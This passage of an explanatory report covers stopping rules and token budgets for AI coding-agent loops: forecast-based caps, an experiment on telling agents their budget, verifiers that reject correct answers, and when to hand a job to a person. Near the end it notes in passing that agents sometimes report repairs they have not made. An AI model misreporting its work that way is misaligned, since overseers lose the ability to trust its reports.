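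The researchers then replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs on 144 tasks. A fixed cap stopped a run when it reached its budget. The forecasting controller stopped it as soon as the tokens already used plus the predicted remainder exceeded the budget. They tried seven budgets, including these three:

| Budget (tokens) | Runs that reached their recorded end | Average use with fixed cap | Average use with forecasts | Saving |
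|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 35% |
| 234,000 | 50% | 190,700 | 141,200 | 26% |
| 604,000 | 90% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 8% |

The same share of runs finished under both methods, and the saving averaged 21.3% across the seven budgets. The saving comes from stopping runs that would have hit the cap anyway, so it shrinks as the budget grows and fewer runs hit the cap.

A run counts as reaching its recorded end even if it failed to solve the task. The replay may also overstate the benefit, because a run that hits its cap can leave behind a working repair. Most of the solutions in Hsu and colleagues' experiment came from such runs, and stopping them earlier might have lost some of those solutions.

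A temporary setback can mislead a controller. In one repair, an error blocked the agent's check at call 14, and the central forecast for the whole run jumped to 282,000 tokens. With a budget of 260,000, a controller using that forecast would have stopped the run. But the agent found a workaround on the next call and finished the repair with a total of 243,000 tokens. A controller using the low end of the forecast range, 191,000, would have let the run continue. In the replay, Ouyang and colleagues chose between low, middle and high forecasts by checking which worked best on other runs.

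### Does it help to tell the agent its budget?

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent budgets sensibly once it knows its limit, in an experiment with 5,835 runs. In the main part, an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, tried to repair 136 small programs four times each. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change what a model does, so one group received a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length that described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

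| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Stating the budget lowered the success rate by 2.8 points compared with the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Under a tighter cap, the difference was −4.2 points. Without the placebo group, stating the budget would have seemed to raise the success rate by 4.4 points. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a neutral line repeated at the same moments.

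The experiment rules out a large benefit from announcing the budget in this setting. It used small programs and mainly one open model, and the agent's only feedback was the number of tests passed. It also tested only one placebo sentence, whose mention of an evaluation may have affected the model, so the 7.2-point gain over saying nothing needs repeating with other wordings. Stronger agents on longer jobs may make better use of a budget, although Hsu and colleagues' agents used more tokens when told theirs.

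The cap itself had a much larger effect, cutting the tokens used per repaired program about twelvefold. But the decision to stop should depend on the cost of each additional repair, not the average. Removing the cap added about 9,500 tokens per run and raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. That is roughly 47,000 tokens per additional repair, or about five cents at $1 per million tokens. A company that values a repaired program at more than that should allow more attempts, even though the average cost per repair rises. This estimate is uncertain, partly because a quarter of the "uncapped" runs hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

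### When the check rejects correct work

The stopping rule treats every rejection as a failed attempt, but the verifier may have rejected a correct answer. Occasional false rejections mostly just lead to extra attempts. A verifier that always rejects the correct answer to a particular task does more harm, because the loop can solve the task, discard the solution and eventually stop as if the task were too hard.

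Suppose the test is broken in this way for 10% of jobs, and the Beta(1, 4) estimate describes the agent's real chance of producing a correct answer. A loop that stops after 15 rejections abandons 21% of the jobs with a sound test and all of the jobs with a broken one. About 35% of the abandoned jobs therefore have a broken test. The agent produced at least one correct answer in 79% of those, so it had already solved 27% of all abandoned jobs.

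A false pass, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, makes a loop stop too soon. False rejections of correct answers waste attempts and lower the estimated chance of success, so the loop gives up on a job it has already solved. After a long series of rejections, the harness should therefore check the verifier before giving up. It can run the verifier on a solution known to be correct, if one exists, or compare the verifier's results with those of a second test. It should also save the most promising rejected answers, since a person may recognise one as correct.

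### Asking a person

Handing the job to a person is a third option, and its value changes how long the loop should keep trying. Suppose a person would finish the job 90% of the time, their time costs $3, and the wait costs the company $1. Handing over is then worth

0.9 × $10 − $3 − $1 = $5

The loop can still try again before asking for help. A successful attempt brings $10, which is $5 more than handing over. Each attempt costs $0.50, so it is worth making only while its chance of success is above 10%. The loop should therefore ask after about five failures instead of stopping after 15. If the wait costs $4, handing over is worth only $2, and the loop should make about 11 attempts before asking.

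A loop does not need to count failures when only a person can remove the obstacle. For example, if the remaining tests need a password that only a manager has, the loop should ask for it at once.

How long a loop waits for a person's answer depends on how many other loops are asking. Suppose one person can handle ten requests an hour, and arrivals and handling times vary at random. In the standard queueing model, the average time from request to answer is 1/(10 − arrivals per hour) hours. With eight requests an hour that is 30 minutes, and with 9.5 it is two hours. Above ten, the queue keeps growing. A shared fault can also make 40 loops ask at once, and the last one then waits four hours. If the harness groups requests that have the same cause, one answer may be enough for all 40.

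The delay can also destabilise the loop. If the orchestrator keeps changing the code while it waits, the person's answer will apply to an old version, just as late test results do. The orchestrator should save the work, stop the agents and release any rented machines. When the answer arrives, it should run the tests again before acting on it, since other people may have changed the code.

A useful request for help lets the person decide without repeating the investigation. For the test-suite loop, it should list the tests that still fail, the approaches already tried and the verifier's evidence against each. It should also give the location of the best version so far, the money spent and the exact decision or permission needed. The harness should take these facts from its own records, because agents sometimes report repairs they haven't made.

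Little is known about how well any of this works in practice. Nabi and colleagues point out that benchmarks can't show what happens when people override caps and resubmit stopped runs, and that finding out would take long field studies in real companies. Resubmitting a run can also undo the stopping rule if the harness treats it as a new job, so the earlier failures should stay on its record unless the person has supplied new information. If nobody answers a request for help, the job should stay stopped, because treating silence as permission would make the request pointless. Repeating the request every few minutes would only make the queue longer.
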